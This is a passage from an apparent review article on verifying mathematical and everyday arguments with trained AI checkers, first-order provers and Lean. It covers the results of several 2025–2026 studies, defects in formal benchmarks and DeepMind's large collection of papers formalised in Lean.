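The researchers also used the method with stronger models to review 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in all of them. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main results survived revision. However, we can't tell how much work the experts had to do without knowing how many other objections were wrong.

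### Training the checker

These procedures leave the model unchanged. Shao and colleagues instead trained DeepSeekMath-V2 to check proofs. They report that a second model, which judges the checker's objections, greatly reduced the number of reported errors that were not in the proofs.

Training alternates between checking and writing proofs. The checker's scores reward the model for writing better proofs, and the model also learns to look for problems in its own work before finishing. As the proofs improve, their flaws become harder to find, so the researchers run the checker many times on new proofs and use the combined results as labels for its next round of training. This saves expensive expert labour. But if the checker always misses a certain kind of flaw, more runs won't reveal it, and proofs with that flaw may enter the training data labelled as sound.

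Kong and colleagues tie the reward more closely to expert judgment by having a second model compare the checker's analysis with what an expert wrote about the same proof. The trained checker, built on a 35-billion-parameter model, reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. Its verdicts had an F1 of 82.1, well above GPT-5.5 at its highest effort, but the score doesn't measure how often it rejected a proof for the right reason.

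A program can also supply the labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label every step of 10,634 proofs and trains checkers on the results. These checkers beat ones trained the same way on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels, on four of five benchmarks. Once trained, they can check ordinary prose without Lean. However, the two training sets contain different proofs, so the gain may come partly from the proofs themselves rather than from Lean's labels. All of *LeanPRM*'s flawed examples are also mistakes by Claude models, and other authors may make different mistakes.

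Nie and colleagues trained only their validator, which needs a simpler label, namely whether a given error is real and serious. With no false alarms allowed on the Putnam solutions, the trained validator caught 85.8%, while the untrained one caught nothing because it sometimes assigned as much confidence to an imaginary error as to a real one. On Hard2Verify, training made no difference, because the untrained validator already confirmed nearly every real error that the search found, and no validator can confirm errors that the search missed.

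### Handing the logic to a program

A program can check whether a step follows if the argument is first translated into a formal language. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system called MATP that does this for short deductive arguments. GPT-4o translates the premises, steps and conclusion into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "all" and "some". An automatic prover called Vampire then tests whether each step follows from the premises, contradicts them or does neither, and whether the correct steps together lead to the conclusion.

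This last test catches arguments whose steps are all correct but don't answer the question. In one case, GPT-3.5 was asked whether Fiona is not big and correctly derived that Anne is big. To test such cases systematically, the researchers built 200 artificial arguments, of which 50 were sound and the rest had false steps, missing steps or both. MATP classified 99% correctly, including all those with missing steps but no false ones. When simply asked to classify them, DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-4o 81%. MATP took about nine seconds per argument, GPT-4o six and DeepSeek-R1 96.

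MATP has more trouble with ordinary language. It failed to process 32% of the cases in FOLIO, a collection of arguments about people, places and events in fairly natural English. Some failures came from wrong labels in FOLIO, but most came from translation. Even a successful translation can change the meaning. In one case, "a pet dog is a type of pet" became "every dog is a pet", which the premises don't support, so MATP faulted a harmless step.

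The failure rate in practice could be higher than 32%. MATP compares Vampire's verdict on the conclusion with the known answer and, if they differ, translates the argument again, up to a limit. Someone checking a new argument has no known answer to compare against, so a bad translation would produce a wrong verdict instead of an error message.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

In practice, Lean handles far more mathematics than first-order provers do, and it rejects any proof with a gap. But it checks only the statement it receives. Suppose a translator writes the missing-case proof in Lean and declares x to be an integer. Lean will accept a completed proof because the theorem is true for integers, even though the original claim about real numbers is false.

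In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for such mismatches in five collections of Lean problems. Some statements leave out a condition or half of the question. Others are wrong because of Lean's conventions, such as 2 − 3 = 0 for natural numbers and 2/0 = 0. A few have contradictory conditions, so anything can be proved from them.

The researchers' automatic tools produced 4,833 warnings on about 10,000 statements, though the total counts different versions of the same collection separately. For 398 of the warnings, the tools could certify a serious defect, such as a counterexample or contradictory conditions. Half of these come from a single collection that declares claims as axioms, which lets a prover "prove" a claim by citing it. These defects distort scores in both directions, because a statement that is too weak is easy to prove and a false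 one is impossible to prove. Two proving models solved none of 20 defective problems. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two.

No program can decide whether a formal statement captures what a person meant, so people or language models must judge this. Ammanamanchi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare 92 Lean statements with the original problems. It caught 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of the mismatches it reported were real. Models were worst at noticing when the translation itself had changed the meaning. Translating an argument into Lean therefore removes almost all doubt about its steps and leaves a shorter text to check, but checking that text has the same weaknesses as checking an ordinary argument.

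A translator built only to produce code that Lean accepts may also repair the proof, replacing a student's bad step with a good one. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) treat this as a failure because their system has to show undergraduates whether their own reasoning works. The system translates each step separately and then shows the student its interpretation in ordinary language, so a student who knows no Lean can spot a wrong translation. It also warns about steps that Lean accepts but that skip too much for the course.

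The problem now exists on a large scale. In early December 2026, Google DeepMind released a collection of research papers that AI had translated into Lean. *DeepMind usa IA para transformar 28 mil artigos científicos em provas matemáticas* (Fraga, 2026) puts the total at nearly 28,000, while *谷歌用AI形式化验证2.4万篇数学论文，1109篇关键结论被证伪* (DoNews, 2026) puts it at about 24,000. Google DeepMind's project site, *Formal Papers*, explains that Lean has checked the proofs, but that people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the papers and whether the major theorems the papers cite are worded correctly.

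According to a machine-generated DoNews report, the collection marks a key claim as refuted in 1,109 papers. The main reasons it gives are that the Lean statement simplifies or narrows the paper's claim, or depends on outside results that nobody has verified. If so, most of these marks are evidence of a bad translation and shouldn't count as errors in the papers. A refuted Lean statement is still a reason to compare it with the paper's original claim.

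### Comparing the methods

The table lists the main results. Differences between rows mean little because the tests, the models and what was counted all vary.

| Method and test | Flaws missed | False alarms | Work per argument | Suitable arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced elaboration, 21 research-level proofs | 0 of 10 | 3 of 11 valid proofs | A written derivation for every step, with web searches | Proofs in prose |
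| Blocks, 16 research-level proofs, one run | 34% of errors | About 23% of objections | A rewrite and a call per block | Proofs in prose |
| Justified changes, 185 exam answers | 8 of 30 wrong answers | 58 of 155 right answers | A rewrite, a call per step and possible repairs | Short answers with clear premises |
| Confirmed errors, 94 research-level answers, untrained | 42% | 5% at most, by choice of threshold | About 187,000 tokens on Hard2Verify | Proofs in prose |
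| First-order logic, 200 artificial arguments | At most 2 of 150 | 0 of 50 | About 9 seconds | Deductions from fully stated premises |

Confirming suspected errors uses half of the 187,000 tokens. That is far more than a single reading uses, but Nie and colleagues found that voting did worse at every budget they tried. Extra computing power therefore seems better used to confirm particular errors than to repeat a general verdict.

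The methods can also be combined. Nie and colleagues used Barkallah and colleagues' blocks to search Hard2Verify for errors and their own validator to confirm them. With a 5% cap on false alarms, gpt-oss-120b caught 94.4% of flawed solutions this way, up from 84.7% with Nie and colleagues' own search. With no false alarms allowed, searching with blocks caught no flawed solutions when the researchers combined repeated verdicts by voting, but 92.6% when they used the validator. Searching with blocks is good for finding possible errors and the validator for rejecting false ones, so it makes sense that they work well together.

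For an important theorem, Lean gives the strongest result, and a person need only read the statement, the definitions and any assumptions. A referee with little time may prefer to see only confirmed errors, since each objection has already passed a second check. Forced elaboration suits someone who would rather deal with a few pedantic objections than accept a false proof, though the evidence for it is the weakest.

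### Arguments that can't be formalised

Formal mathematics is expanding quickly. *AutoformBot* (2026), a Meta project, used thousands of AI agents to turn 26 textbooks into more than 45,000 Lean definitions and proofs. The lack of existing formalisations is therefore becoming less of an obstacle to checking mathematical arguments. Arguments about policy, medicine or history are hard to formalise mainly because their terms are vague and their premises make the conclusions more likely without proving them.

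Written premises still help with some of these. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Saldivar and Slivinski's system accepted all seven answers in general physics but only seven of 22 in organic chemistry, where the reasoning is harder to break into justified changes. It declined 31 answers across all subjects, and 26 of them were right. The researchers suggest adding new kinds of justification for measurements, statistical inferences and modelling assumptions. Barkallah and colleagues also expect their blocks to work outside mathematics, but they tested only proofs.

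For an everyday argument, the list of premises may be more useful than the verdict. For example, a comment that relies on a talk-show host's claims about rising seas assumes that the host is a reliable source on the subject. If it relied on an oceanographer instead, it would assume the same about the oceanographer. Writing down both premises makes it easy to see why the second argument is better.

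A hasty generalisation depends on the premise that the observed cases are typical. The experts who disagreed about which CoCoLoFa comments were hasty generalisations would probably disagree about that premise too. A checker can identify the premise they disagree about, but it can't resolve the disagreement.
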